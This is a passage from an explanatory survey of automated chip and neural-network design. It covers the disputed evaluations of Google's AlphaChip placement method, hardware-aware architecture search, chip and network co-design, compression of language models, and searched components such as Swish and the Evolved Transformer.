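The main outside tests come from the University of California, San Diego. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) posted a first study in February 2023 and later rewrote it as *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. Both versions use the code Google released in 2022. Google describes AlphaChip as fully open source, but it supplies the force model and the proxy calculation only as compiled programs. For the first study, Cheng and colleagues worked out what these programs did and wrote their own versions.

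The 2023 study concluded that simulated annealing and human experts generally did better than AlphaChip. Goldie and colleagues replied that the study had tested a severely weakened version. They complained mainly that it had not been pre-trained, which they compared to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a copy that had never seen a game. They also objected to the small amount of computing and the old manufacturing processes, and they pointed to training curves on the study's project website that had not levelled off. The updated study changed most of these conditions.

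| | *Nature* paper | 2023 study | Updated study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs generating trial layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training rounds | Until convergence | 200 | Usually 400 |
| Process (nm) | 7 or smaller | 45 and 12 | 45, 12 and 7 |

Cheng and colleagues kept eight GPUs because Google's engineers had recommended that number in a 2022 paper. According to the same paper, running more programs to generate layouts would speed up training without changing the outcome. To check that they were running AlphaChip properly, Cheng's team trained it on the only test case Google has made public, a 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Google's reference result has a proxy cost of 0.787, where lower is better. Cheng's team got 0.772 when training from scratch and 0.761 with the pre-trained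 network. These results answer the complaint about computing fairly well, at least for a block of that size.

Later tests did not support the first study's suggestion that AlphaChip benefited from positions that a commercial tool assigned to the cells beforehand, which would have meant that part of its success was due to that tool. Goldie and colleagues removed those positions for a TPU block and saw no loss of quality. The updated study also found no benefit from them.

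The updated study still doesn't test AlphaChip as Google would run it today. Google now recommends a newer program, DREAMPlace, for spreading out the cell clusters. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because they wanted to test the claims made in 2021, not reinforcement learning combined with other techniques known to work.

### Nine cases

Cheng and colleagues used three open-source designs: Ariane, BlackParrot with 220 macros, and MemPool Group with 324. They laid out each design in three manufacturing processes, one of which, the 7-nanometre process, is an academic model, for nine cases in all. Engineers at IBM, ETH Zurich and the university supplied human layouts, each made in under 12 hours. Cheng and colleagues measured every layout after a commercial tool had placed the cells and routed all the wires, a later and stricter checkpoint than the one in the *Nature*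 paper.

They also strengthened simulated annealing. Google's version used 80 independent runs, whereas theirs does 80 runs in parallel and, at nine points, copies the best eight layouts over all the others. Their version also adds moves that relocate a macro to any position or shuffle several at once. Google's could only swap two macros, shift one to a neighbouring cell or flip one.

Annealing had the best proxy cost of any method in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip had the best in the other three, the three versions of MemPool Group, the largest design. After routing, annealing had less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, but AlphaChip did better on total negative slack. Cheng and colleagues count six cases in which AlphaChip beat annealing on that measure, although their table supports at most five.

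Noise could easily change that last count. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane, and its total negative slack ranged from 59.9 to 355.0 nanoseconds. Ten annealing runs on the same design ranged from 37.3 to 141.1. The nine-case comparison used only one of those annealing runs for this design, which was the worst of the ten. Pre-trained AlphaChip's 105.0 is better than that run but worse than the average of all ten, 93.7. The two methods are therefore too close to separate on timing. The difference in wire length is more reliable, because wire length hardly varied between runs.

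Human experts did better than either method on the large designs. In five of the six cases with BlackParrot or MemPool Group, the human layout beat pre-trained AlphaChip on every measure the *Nature* paper had used to compare methods after placement, except congestion, which Cheng and colleagues replaced with a count of routing violations. In the sixth case, the human layout was worse only in total cell area, which was less than 0.1% larger. The results were more mixed on Ariane, the design closest in kind to Google's public example.

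A commercial placer from Cadence, one of the main suppliers of EDA software, produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases and never needed more than two hours on eight processor threads. Goldie and colleagues had objected to this comparison because the tool came out years after AlphaChip and might even have built on it. Cheng and colleagues responded by running versions dating back to 2019. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the oldest version's layout had 13% less wire than pre-trained AlphaChip's, but more total negative slack (128.6 nanoseconds against 105.0).

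The methods need vastly different amounts of computation. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, fine-tuning AlphaChip took 64 hours on a GPU server and five other servers, or about 21,500 processor-hours if each GPU counts as ten processors. Annealing took 896 processor-hours and the Cadence placer took 2.6. At the cloud prices that Cheng and colleagues quote, the AlphaChip run would cost about $2,100 and the annealing run $36. Both sums are small next to the price of a mask set, and a slightly better layout would easily justify the larger one, though the expense is a stronger objection when the layout is no better.

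Pre-training, which Google had complained about most, helped less than the *Nature* paper would suggest. On the three ordinary Ariane cases, the pre-trained network took about as long to converge as one trained from scratch. Pre-training made a real difference on a version of Google's public test case that Cheng and colleagues had enlarged fourfold, to 532 macros, where three attempts to train from scratch failed. The pre-trained network converged after 189 hours at a cost of 0.707, but annealing reached 0.693 in 10 hours, with 12% less wire.

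However, Google's network was pre-trained on TPU blocks, and the test designs are other kinds of circuit, mostly in other manufacturing processes, so it might need more training to adapt to them. Cheng and colleagues tried pre-training on more relevant material, mirrored and shifted versions of the target design, but this gave worse layouts than Google's network did. Near-copies of one circuit may be poor training material. Pre-training on twenty varied blocks from the same family as the target would be a better test, but only Google has those blocks.

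### A better proxy score and a worse layout

The case of Ariane at 45 nanometres shows in detail what can go wrong with a proxy. The updated study weights congestion and density by 0.5 each. For AlphaChip trained from scratch, the cost is

0.102 + 0.5 × 0.973 + 0.5 × 0.518 = 0.848,

and for the human layout it is

0.107 + 0.5 × 1.376 + 0.5 × 0.738 = 1.164.

By this measure the human layout is 37% worse, so a program minimising the measure would reject it. After routing, the two layouts used the same power and almost the same length of wire. But the human layout came closer to meeting its timing targets, with a total negative slack of 46.8 nanoseconds against 119.1 for AlphaChip's, and a worst miss of 88 picoseconds against 140.

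Nearly all of the difference in proxy cost comes from congestion and density. The proxy heavily penalised the extra crowding in the human layout, but both layouts completed routing without breaking a manufacturing rule, so the crowding did no visible harm. The proxy cost keeps falling as a program spreads components out, even after the wires have enough room, and it doesn't measure whether signals arrive on time.

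The weights affect the size of this error. Goldie and colleagues argue that the congestion and density terms need adjusting for older processes such as this one. If the terms are scaled the same way, the weights of 0.01 from the *Nature* paper would give costs of 0.117 and 0.128. The human layout would still rank second, but by a much smaller margin.

Since AlphaChip's timing varies so much from run to run, one pair of layouts could mislead. The mismatch is starkest on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, where six methods can be compared:

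| Method | Proxy cost | Total negative slack (ns) | Wire after routing (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 3,012.8 | 28.9 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 1,486.5 | 33.2 |
| Cadence placer | 1.024 | 356.2 | 23.1 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 1,203.4 | 47.8 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 868.0 | 26.9 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 321.9 | 25.9 |

Apart from the Cadence placer, the order by timing is exactly the reverse of the order by proxy cost. Annealing has the best proxy cost and by far the worst timing. This weakens the case for AlphaChip, but also part of the case against it. Annealing's wins on proxy cost in six of nine cases show that it optimises Google's formula better, but because the formula is a poor one, they don't show that it makes better chips. The methods should be compared on wire, timing and power after routing.

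Cheng and colleagues also measured directly how well the proxy cost agrees with the final measurements. They took 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and ranked them by proxy cost and by each final measurement. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The second column gives the results of a similar experiment in the 2023 study, on Ariane at 45 nanometres.

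| Final measurement | Tau, 7 nm | Tau, 45 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Wire after routing | 0.402 | 0.257 |
| Power | 0.320 | 0.048 |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 0.200 |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 0.048 |
| Cell area | 0.058 | −0.010 |

A tau of 0.402 means the proxy ranks about 70% of pairs of layouts correctly for wire length. For total negative slack, a tau of 0.090 means about 55%, which can't be distinguished from guessing with only 30 layouts.

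Goldie and colleagues make three replies to the 2023 figures. They say that a weak positive correlation is normal for machine learning, since language models learn by guessing the next word, which is also only loosely related to what people want from them. They cite AutoDMP, another placement program, whose developers found that similar proxies did correlate with the final measurements. And they object that the experiment kept only layouts with a low proxy cost. This last objection has merit, because any correlation shrinks when the layouts are all much alike, and the proxy may be very good at telling a terrible layout from a decent one. But a search soon discards the terrible layouts and spends most of its time choosing among decent ones, where the proxy provides almost no information about timing.

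Shared weights similarly gave the ENAS controller misleading accuracy estimates, but researchers could replace those estimates with true accuracies from a table. No such table exists for chip layouts, and nobody is likely to make a large one because each evaluation can take up to 72 hours.

Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, try to get around this by learning the reward from layouts that experts have already made. They blame the reward for the gap between reinforcement learning and human experts, and think that much of what experts know is too hard to write down as a formula. A finished layout doesn't record the order in which the expert worked, so they assume one and turn the layout into a series of steps, each with the macros placed so far and the expert's position for the next. In one version, a neural network learns to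 give the expert's position a higher reward than a random legal position. If r(e) and r(x) are the two rewards, training raises

log σ(r(e) − r(x)),

where σ is a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A second version infers the reward from the expert's whole series of steps.

Chen and colleagues test a reward by counting how often it ranks the expert's position above a set of random ones. The reward used by MaskPlace, an earlier method that favours short wires, did so in only 12% of steps on a design named superblue1. The version trained on pairs reached 100% on superblue1 but only 9% on superblue18, a quite different design, which was no better than an untrained network, because it had memorised the example. The version trained on whole series scored 78% on superblue1 and 38% on superblue18. When this second version was used with MaskPlace's policy network and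 training method, the resulting layouts had on average 9% less wire than MaskPlace's on seven unseen designs, and less total negative slack on six of them.

Changing only the reward improved the layouts, which supports the diagnosis that the formula was a large part of the problem. But Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with AlphaChip or with simulated annealing, and they needed 50 expert-assisted layouts of one design for each set of tests. A reward based on what experts do may bring a program up to their level, but it is not obvious how such a reward could identify a layout better than theirs.

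### Interests on both sides, and what only Google can test

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Google has patented the method, and Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which develops AI for chip design. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, the program that the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Cadence, whose placer did well in their tests, allowed them to publish the scripts for its tools.

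Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, published a meta-analysis of the evidence in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. He accused Goldie and colleagues of questionable practices, including selective reporting. They deny this and say that he offers no evidence. They also object that he did not disclose that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, or that one of the studies he relied on, an unpublished comparison from inside Google that favoured annealing, was partly his own work. They say a Google committee had refused to release that comparison because its data did not support its conclusions. The meta-analysis contains no new measurements, so the case against AlphaChip rests mainly on the San Diego experiments.

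*Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum in September 2024. Goldie and colleagues quote one of the journal's editors as finding "little that actually needs correcting". The journal thus stood by the paper, but its editorial review was not a replication. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published replication by outsiders as of November 2025, while Google says a second internal team reproduced the results before the company released the code. The dispute also reached a California court. According to a 2022 filing there, a Google employee who suspected fraud had told an investigator he had no evidence of it.

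The two strongest pieces of evidence conflict. In Google's blind study, AlphaChip beat two commercial placers on most of 20 TPU blocks. In the San Diego tests, a commercial placer made shorter wires than AlphaChip on all nine open cases. Both results could be right. AlphaChip may have learned placement patterns that suit TPU blocks and little else, or its proxy may work better on the processes for which Google tuned it. Google's engineers may also have run the commercial tools in 2020 with settings that made them perform worse.

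To decide among these explanations, an independent team would need the 20 blocks used for pre-training and a set of unseen TPU blocks. The team could then run AlphaChip, the stronger version of annealing and current commercial placers several times each on the same blocks, and measure every layout after routing. Google has released the trained network but keeps the blocks confidential, as chip companies generally do. The only Google test case that outsiders have is its public version of Ariane, which lacks the timing data needed for a full evaluation, so they can compare wire length and proxy cost but not chip speed.

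## Fitting networks to chips and chips to networks

AlphaChip arranges the parts of a chip that engineers have already designed. Other programs try to match chips with the networks they run. Some search for a network that is fast on an existing chip, some search for a chip that suits existing networks, and a few search for both at once. This joint search is the closest precedent for AI systems that are developed together with their hardware. Networks fitted to existing chips have been used in products, but the chips found by search that are described below exist only in simulation.

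### Timing every candidate on a phone

The early architecture searches aimed at accuracy alone. Researchers who also wanted speed usually counted multiply-add operations, which is a poor proxy. In *MnasNet* (2018), a Google team points out that a small NASNet needs slightly fewer operations per picture than the hand-designed MobileNet (564 million against 575 million) but takes 183 milliseconds on a Pixel 1 phone, against 113. So the team ran every candidate on real phones and put the measured time into the reward:

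reward = accuracy × (latency ÷ target)^w.

Latency is the time the phone takes to process one picture. A network's reward is its accuracy multiplied by (latency/target)^w, and the team set w to −0.07. A network that runs 10% over the target therefore keeps 1.1^−0.07, or 99.3%, of its reward. At 75% accuracy, the lost 0.7% is about half a percentage point, so the slower network can score higher than one running exactly at the target if it is more than half a point more accurate.

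The team chose w using a rule of thumb that doubling the latency usually raises accuracy by a relative 5% or so. They wanted two networks related in this way to earn the same reward, which requires 1.05 × 2^w = 1, so w ≈ −0.07. People thus decided how much accuracy to trade for speed, and the program searched for networks that scored well under that decision. Because the penalty is mild, a search with a target of 75 milliseconds also tried networks below 40 milliseconds and above 110. This range is useful to a developer who wants several networks from one search, but not to one who needs an exact latency, so TuNAS later used a reward with a sharp peak at the target.

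The team also changed the search space. MnasNet divides the network into blocks and lets each have its own type of layer, repeated within the block, whereas NASNet repeats the same cells throughout the network. With 432 options per layer, five blocks allow about 10^13 networks, compared with 10^39 if fifteen layers were chosen separately. Depth and width stay close to those of MobileNetV2, a hand-designed network, with up to one layer more or fewer per block and up to a quarter more or fewer filters.

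One search trained about 8,000 networks for five epochs each and took 4.5 days on 64 TPUs. The main result, MnasNet-A1, classified 75.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly in 78 milliseconds. MobileNetV2 reached 72.0% in 75 milliseconds, and a widened version 74.7% in 143. A further experiment separates the two changes:

| Reward | Search space | Latency (ms) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | NASNet's cells | 183 | 74.0 |
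| Accuracy and latency | NASNet's cells | 100 | 72.0 |
| Accuracy and latency | MnasNet's blocks | 78 | 75.2 |

The new reward alone made the networks faster but less accurate. Speed and accuracy both improved only when the team also gave the program a better set of designs to search. Part of the searched network's lead over MobileNetV2 came from squeeze-and-excitation, a hand-designed add-on that strengthens or weakens each channel according to the picture. Without it, the network reached 74.5% accuracy. The TuNAS team later traced about half of the remaining lead to the training recipe.

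### Improvements from outside the search space

*Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) describes how Google researchers made MnasNet-A1 faster, partly with a second program, NetAdapt, and partly by hand. NetAdapt generates slightly smaller versions of a network, each faster by at least 1% of the original latency. It trains each version briefly, keeps the one that loses the least accuracy per millisecond saved, and repeats until it reaches the target latency.

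The researchers then looked for slow layers themselves. Near its end, the network expanded its features at each of 49 positions in the picture and then averaged over the positions. The researchers moved the averaging before the expansion, so that the expansion happened only once. This saved 7 milliseconds, or 11% of the running time, with almost no loss of accuracy. Halving the number of filters in the first layer saved another 2 milliseconds. The search space contained neither change, so a longer search would not have found them.

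On a Pixel 1, the finished MobileNetV3-Large matches MnasNet-A1's 75.2% accuracy but takes 51 milliseconds instead of 71. (MnasNet's developers had measured 78.) The two changes made by hand account for roughly 9 of the 20 milliseconds saved. The researchers also replaced swish, a function that many networks apply to the output of a layer, with an approximation that takes less computation. They added a fast implementation of the approximation to TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on phones. Without that implementation the network takes about 57 milliseconds, so some of its speed comes from changing the software to suit the network.

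Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used search for only one small network and derived seven larger ones with a formula. They ran the MnasNet search with a count of operations in place of latency, because they had no particular device in mind. To enlarge the result, EfficientNet-B0, they raise three quantities together:

depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, picture height and width × 1.15^φ.

The number of operations grows in proportion to the depth, the square of the width and the square of the picture size, so each increase of φ by 1 multiplies the operations by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15², or about 1.9. Tan and Le chose the form of the rule and found the three constants by trying a small grid of values on B0.

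B0 reached an ImageNet accuracy of 77.1%. The largest version, B7, reached 84.3%, which matched the record at the time with 66 million weights instead of the record holder's 557 million. It also ran 6.1 times as fast on an ordinary processor. The seven points between B0 and B7 come from scaling, which also works on networks that people designed. The same scaling rule raised ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 78.8%, while adding only depth, with about the same amount of computation, raised it to 78.1%.

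Starting from a network found by search still seems to matter. MobileNetV2, enlarged by the same method to 1.3 billion operations, reached 77.4% accuracy, while EfficientNet-B2 reached 80.1% with 1.0 billion. However, Tan and Le say that training settings customised for EfficientNet contributed to its results, and this comparison can't separate the effect of those settings from that of the architecture.

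### One network that contains many

MnasNet's search has to run again for every new phone or latency target. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, train a single large network from which a developer can cut out smaller ones that work without further training. It has five units of two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three filter sizes, so nine options. The number of sub-networks is

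(9² + 9³ + 9⁴)^5 ≈ 2 × 10^19,

and they all share 7.7 million weights.

Training random sub-networks from the start lowers their accuracy considerably, because they pull the shared weights in different directions. Cai and colleagues begin with the largest network instead and add smaller ones in stages:

1. Train the network with every layer, full width and the largest filters.
2. Allow smaller filters. The centre of a 7-by-7 filter, after a small learned adjustment, serves as the 5-by-5 filter.
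3. Allow fewer layers by dropping the last ones in a unit.
4. Allow narrower layers by ranking the channels by the size of their weights and keeping the largest.

In the later stages, the smaller networks also learn to imitate the outputs of the largest one.

To choose a sub-network for a device, Cai and colleagues measure the accuracy of 16,000 random sub-networks and train a model to predict the accuracy of the rest. They estimate latency from a table of timings for the device, then run an evolutionary search using the predicted accuracy and latency. Collecting the accuracy data takes 40 GPU-hours and only has to be done once, regardless of the number of devices.

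ENAS also scored candidates with shared weights, but then discarded the weights and retrained the winner, so a misleading score could make the search pick a poor network. Here the developer ships the shared weights, so the measured accuracy is that of the product, and only the predictions are still proxies. Cai and colleagues report up to 4 points more accuracy than MobileNetV3, or the same accuracy at 1.5 times the speed. Their networks also won tracks in two Low Power Computer Vision Challenges, which is better evidence than a comparison that developers run themselves.

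### Searching for the chip

Because EfficientNet's design was chosen by counting operations, it runs badly on Google's own chips. *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zhang, Huda and colleagues, 2021) reports that EfficientNet-B7 uses only 14.8% of the computing capacity of a TPU v3. The cause is depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately. It accounts for 5% of B7's operations but 65% of its running time. The TPU multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 by 128 multipliers, and a 3-by-3 depthwise convolution can use at most 9 of every 128.

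Their program, FAST, leaves the network alone and searches for a chip to run it:

1. A general-purpose optimiser proposes a chip through 16 settings, such as the number and size of the multiplier grids and the amount of memory.
2. A simulator works out how to run each layer of the network on that chip.
3. A second program decides which data should stay on the chip between layers, since fetching data from outside memory is slow.
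4. The simulator estimates speed and power, and the optimiser uses the result for its next proposal.

The settings allow about 10^13 chips. Including the ways to schedule the work and place the data raises the number of combinations to 10^2300. One search runs 5,000 trials of ten minutes to two hours each. Zhang and colleagues ran each search strategy five times on B7, and a swarm method overtook random search after more than 2,000 trials.

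Chips that FAST designed for a single network averaged 3.7 times the TPU v3's performance per watt of peak power, and one chip designed for five networks together delivered 2.4 times. One of FAST's designs for B7 has 64 grids of 32 by 32 multipliers and four times the TPU's main on-chip memory. It uses 61% of its computing capacity.

Zhang and colleagues built none of these chips, so all the gains are simulated. They also simulated the TPU v3 on the same newer manufacturing process, so that any optimistic assumptions would favour it as well as their own designs. The simulator came within about 8% of a real TPU v3's speed on average, but it may be less accurate for very different chips. The TPU v3 also has to train networks across thousands of chips, while FAST's designs only run trained networks, so part of their advantage may come from leaving out what training requires.

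Whether such a chip would save money overall depends mainly on how many a company needs. A chip with S times the performance per dollar saves a share of 1 − 1/S of the old cost. Replacing 8,000 old chips with ones that have 1.5 times the performance per dollar therefore saves the cost of 2,667 old chips, while replacing 2,000 with ones that have 100 times the performance per dollar saves the cost of only 1,980. Using public figures for salaries, masks and electricity, Zhang and colleagues estimate that their designs would break even at between 2,164 and 3,534 chips.

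### Searching for both together

*Rethinking Co-design of Neural Architectures and Hardware Accelerators* (Zhou, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses one controller to choose both the network and the chip. The chip is a small Google accelerator for phones and similar devices, with seven adjustable settings that allow 50,000 configurations. Pairing these with the paper's smallest set of networks gives about 7 × 10^16 combinations. The reward is MnasNet's with a second factor for chip area, which may not exceed the default configuration's. The full version of the search briefly trains 2,000 to 5,000 networks on ImageNet and uses a simulator to estimate latency and energy.

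| Size | Network | Chip | Accuracy (%) | Latency (ms) | Energy (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Found by search | Default | 75.3 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Medium | EfficientNet-B1, simplified | Default | 76.9 | 0.51 | 1.50 |
| Medium | Found by joint search | Searched | 77.9 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Large | Found by search | Default | 78.2 | 0.74 | 1.75 |
| Large | EfficientNet-B3, simplified | Default | 78.8 | 0.72 | 2.28 |
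| Large | Found by joint search | Searched | 79.5 | 0.72 | 1.46 |

For the large networks, letting the search change the chip as well as the network raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut energy use by 17%. The accuracy gain probably overstates the benefit of changing the chip. At both sizes, the search on the default chip found a network less accurate than an equally fast EfficientNet, so it evidently missed good networks. The networks from the joint search were 1.0 and 0.7 points more accurate than the EfficientNets and used 25% and 36% less energy. These figures also come from simulation, and Zhou and colleagues didn't build the chips the search found.

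They also tried choosing the chip for a fixed network, then the best network for that chip. With the same number of trials, this did much worse than the joint search. Doubling the trials helped, but the quality of the result varied widely with the starting network.

*NAAS* (Lin, 2021) widens the chip side of the search to include the connections between processing units and how the compiler assigns work to them. Measured by energy multiplied by running time, its results are 3.0 and 1.9 times better than those of two earlier joint searches. According to the survey *HERCULES* (2026), the combined search spaces are so large and irregular that researchers tend to rely on two proxies, shared weights and learned predictions.

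### Cutting language models to size

Training thousands of large language models to compare their architectures would be too expensive, so most of these searches alter a finished model. NVIDIA first applied its Puzzle method to Meta's Llama models to make members of its Llama-Nemotron family. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) describes the method's three steps. First, engineers define alternatives for each layer of the original model that use fewer computing resources. The program then scores every alternative for its speed and its effect on accuracy. Finally, a solver picks one alternative per layer to get the best total score within limits on memory and speed.

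Scoring layers separately makes the search practical. A model with 40 layers and ten alternatives for each has 10^40 possible versions but only 400 pieces to score. The method assumes that the effect of one replacement depends little on the others. Developers then train the assembled model further to recover performance lost through the replacements.

*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies the method to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Many of its layers hold a large set of small sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. The developers removed experts, more from some layers than from others. In some layers they also replaced full attention, which compares each word with all the earlier ones, with a version that covers only a limited number of recent words. The resulting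 model has 88 billion weights and produces text 2.82 times as fast as the original on a single NVIDIA H100 processor.

In the developers' own tests, the smaller model's average score was 100.8% of the original's when both reasoned at length and 108.2% when both reasoned briefly. But the smaller model had also received extra reinforcement learning, so the scores don't show how the architectural changes alone affected quality. The developers add that generating text faster doesn't always produce an answer sooner, because a model that writes twice as fast but needs twice as many words saves no time.

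In October 2026 NVIDIA described a model cut from 120 billion weights to 74 billion so that a compressed version would fit in 24 gigabytes of memory. In *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), a program ranks the experts in each layer by importance, much as Once-for-All ranks channels, and learns how many to keep while the smaller model is trained to imitate the original.

Two other models from 2025 were designed with related searches. Yuxian Gu and colleagues built Jet-Nemotron by starting from a trained model and searching mainly over its attention layers. Liquid AI's search for LFM2 was closer to MnasNet's, because the company timed candidate designs on the kinds of device that would run them. People had designed the original models and the alternative layers, and the searches determined how much of each part to keep and where to put it.

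### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Fitting networks to existing chips could make this problem worse. A search that times every candidate on today's chip rejects designs that run slowly on it, even if another chip would run them well. Chip designers then tune the next chip for the networks in use, which the search selected to suit the old one.

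Some evidence supports each half of this cycle. On Google's small accelerators, an ordinary convolution can use the hardware up to three times as efficiently as a depthwise one, so Zhou and colleagues added ordinary convolutions to their search space. They also say that engineers judge chip designs on benchmarks that stay the same for long periods, so chips often run newer features of networks badly or not at all. The survey *Enable Deep Learning on Mobile Devices* (2022) likewise observes that accelerators mostly target common architectures. One economic reason is that, by the break-even estimate for FAST, only a network that already runs on thousands of chips can justify a chip of its own. Software also constrains network design. NVIDIA's engineers trimmed one type of layer by the same amount throughout Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle because the software that runs the model could not handle varying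 sizes.

EfficientNet is a counterexample, at least in part. It became popular even though it ran badly on TPUs, and its popularity led Google researchers to look for a chip that would run it well. Tan and Le had not optimised it for any particular device, and a search that timed candidates on a TPU would probably have rejected it. Joint search is a more systematic solution, because neither the network nor the chip has to fit an existing design of the other. But it can only choose among chips that its settings describe, and Zhang and colleagues designed their settings to cover the accelerator families already in use.

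### What use in products proves

Zhang and colleagues count EfficientNet among Google's production models. A company that runs a network for millions of users learns whether it is accurate and fast enough on real devices, and whether it fails on pictures unlike those in the benchmark. Production use therefore addresses the worry that a network found by automated search might merely exploit quirks of its evaluator, as Thompson's circuit exploited quirks of one chip.

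Adoption in products is much weaker evidence about the search itself, because companies adopt a whole package that includes human work, namely MobileNetV3's rearranged final layers, EfficientNet's scaling rule and the training recipes. *MnasNet* reports no comparison with random search in its own search space. The nearest substitute is the TuNAS experiment, which suggests that search does contribute when speed matters as well as accuracy, though it did not isolate the effect of the search strategy. Designing chips and networks together lacks even the evidence from products, since the gains that Zhou and colleagues report have not yet been tested on a manufactured chip.

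## What searched designs contributed to later AI models

A company may replace a searched network after a few years, but if the search found something of lasting value, later designers should have used it in their own models. Nearly all large language models are Transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published in 2017. A Transformer is a stack of similar blocks, each with two main parts. The attention layer lets each word draw on information from other words. The feed-forward layer then processes each word separately, with two matrix multiplications and a simple function between them. Between 2017 and 2023, several teams, mostly at Google, used search to improve parts of this design or its training procedure.

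### Swish

The function between the two multiplications is called the activation function. Without it, the two multiplications would reduce to one. For years the usual choice was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le looked for a better one. Their program built candidates from units that apply a simple function, such as a square or a sine, to each of two inputs and combine the results, for example by adding them. The full lists had 25 functions of one input and 10 ways of combining two, so a single unit allows 25 × 25 × 10 = 6,250 candidates, few enough to try them all. For spaces of about 10^12 candidates, they used a controller like Zoph and Le's. They scored each candidate by training a small network that used it on CIFAR-10.

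The winner, which they named Swish, was

x × σ(βx), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

and β is a constant or a trainable number. With β = 1, Swish turns 2 into 1.76 and −1 into −0.27, where ReLU gives 2 and 0. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points in a small NASNet and by 0.6 in a larger hand-designed network. Swish did better than ReLU on all nine kinds of model that Ramachandran and colleagues compared. Its lead over other hand-made functions was less consistent. Softplus, an older one, beat it on two of three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

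Swish was also less new than it seemed. Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that the version with β = 1 is identical to a unit that Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning. Hendrycks and Gimpel had described it in 2016 as the SiLU. The search's list of ten ways to combine two inputs included σ(x₁) × x₂, which becomes Swish when both inputs are x, so people had put almost the whole function into the search space. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) still calls it the first activation function to come from an automated search, which fairly describes how it became known.

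Swish reached language models through a hand-made combination. In 2020 Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, proposed feed-forward layers with a gate. Such a layer computes two different linear transformations of its input, passes one through an activation function, and multiplies the results:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(W₁x) × (W₂x).

SwiGLU has spread more widely than any other searched component. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama models use it, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the standard choices for a current Transformer.

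### The Evolved Transformer and the cost of finding it

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Le and Liang, 2019) searched for a better version of the whole Transformer block. The evolutionary search started with copies of the Transformer instead of random networks. It trained candidates directly on English-to-German translation. To save computing time, it trained each one briefly and continued only with those that met a rising performance threshold.

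Translation quality is usually measured by BLEU, which scores how closely a translation overlaps with human ones from 0 to 100. The Evolved Transformer reached 29.8. According to So and colleagues, it matched the quality of the large original Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights, and at 7 million weights it scored 0.7 points higher. Two years later, *Scalable Transformers for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reported 29.7 for a network with 221 million weights, close to the Evolved Transformer's 218 million. Its developers had trained one large Transformer containing many smaller ones for three days on eight GPUs, then used random search to pick this network from the smaller ones.

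Google built its 2020 chatbot Meena, with 2.6 billion weights, from Evolved Transformer blocks. Meena's successor, LaMDA, used an ordinary Transformer, and the block found by search did not become standard elsewhere.

The search became better known for its supposed emissions and price. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated that it would have emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide on ordinary GPUs, roughly as much as five cars over their lifetimes. They estimated that running it on Google's TPUs would have cost $44,000 to $147,000. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) compares its own $1,250 search with the upper figure, rounded to $150,000. David Patterson and colleagues at Google replied in 2021 that the search had actually emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than the estimate. They found that Strubell and colleagues had overestimated by a factor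 of nearly five by assuming average hardware in an average data centre. The remaining factor of about 19 arose because Strubell and colleagues had assumed full-size candidates, while the search had trained small ones. If the second correction also applies to the price, the $150,000 falls to about $8,000.

The developers of the Evolved Transformer were among Patterson's co-authors. They had an interest in reporting a low figure, but they also had the records, whereas Strubell's team had to estimate because the original paper did not report energy use. The lower figure is probably much closer to the truth. Even an energy-intensive search would be worthwhile if thousands of later training runs used the result, but few did.

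### More than forty changes in one codebase

By 2021 researchers had proposed many improvements to the Transformer, but practitioners had adopted few of them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt more than forty of them in Google's T5 software for their paper *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They compared each with the same baseline model, which had 223 million weights. They kept the data and training settings fixed, and in most cases also kept either the number of weights or the amount of computation fixed.

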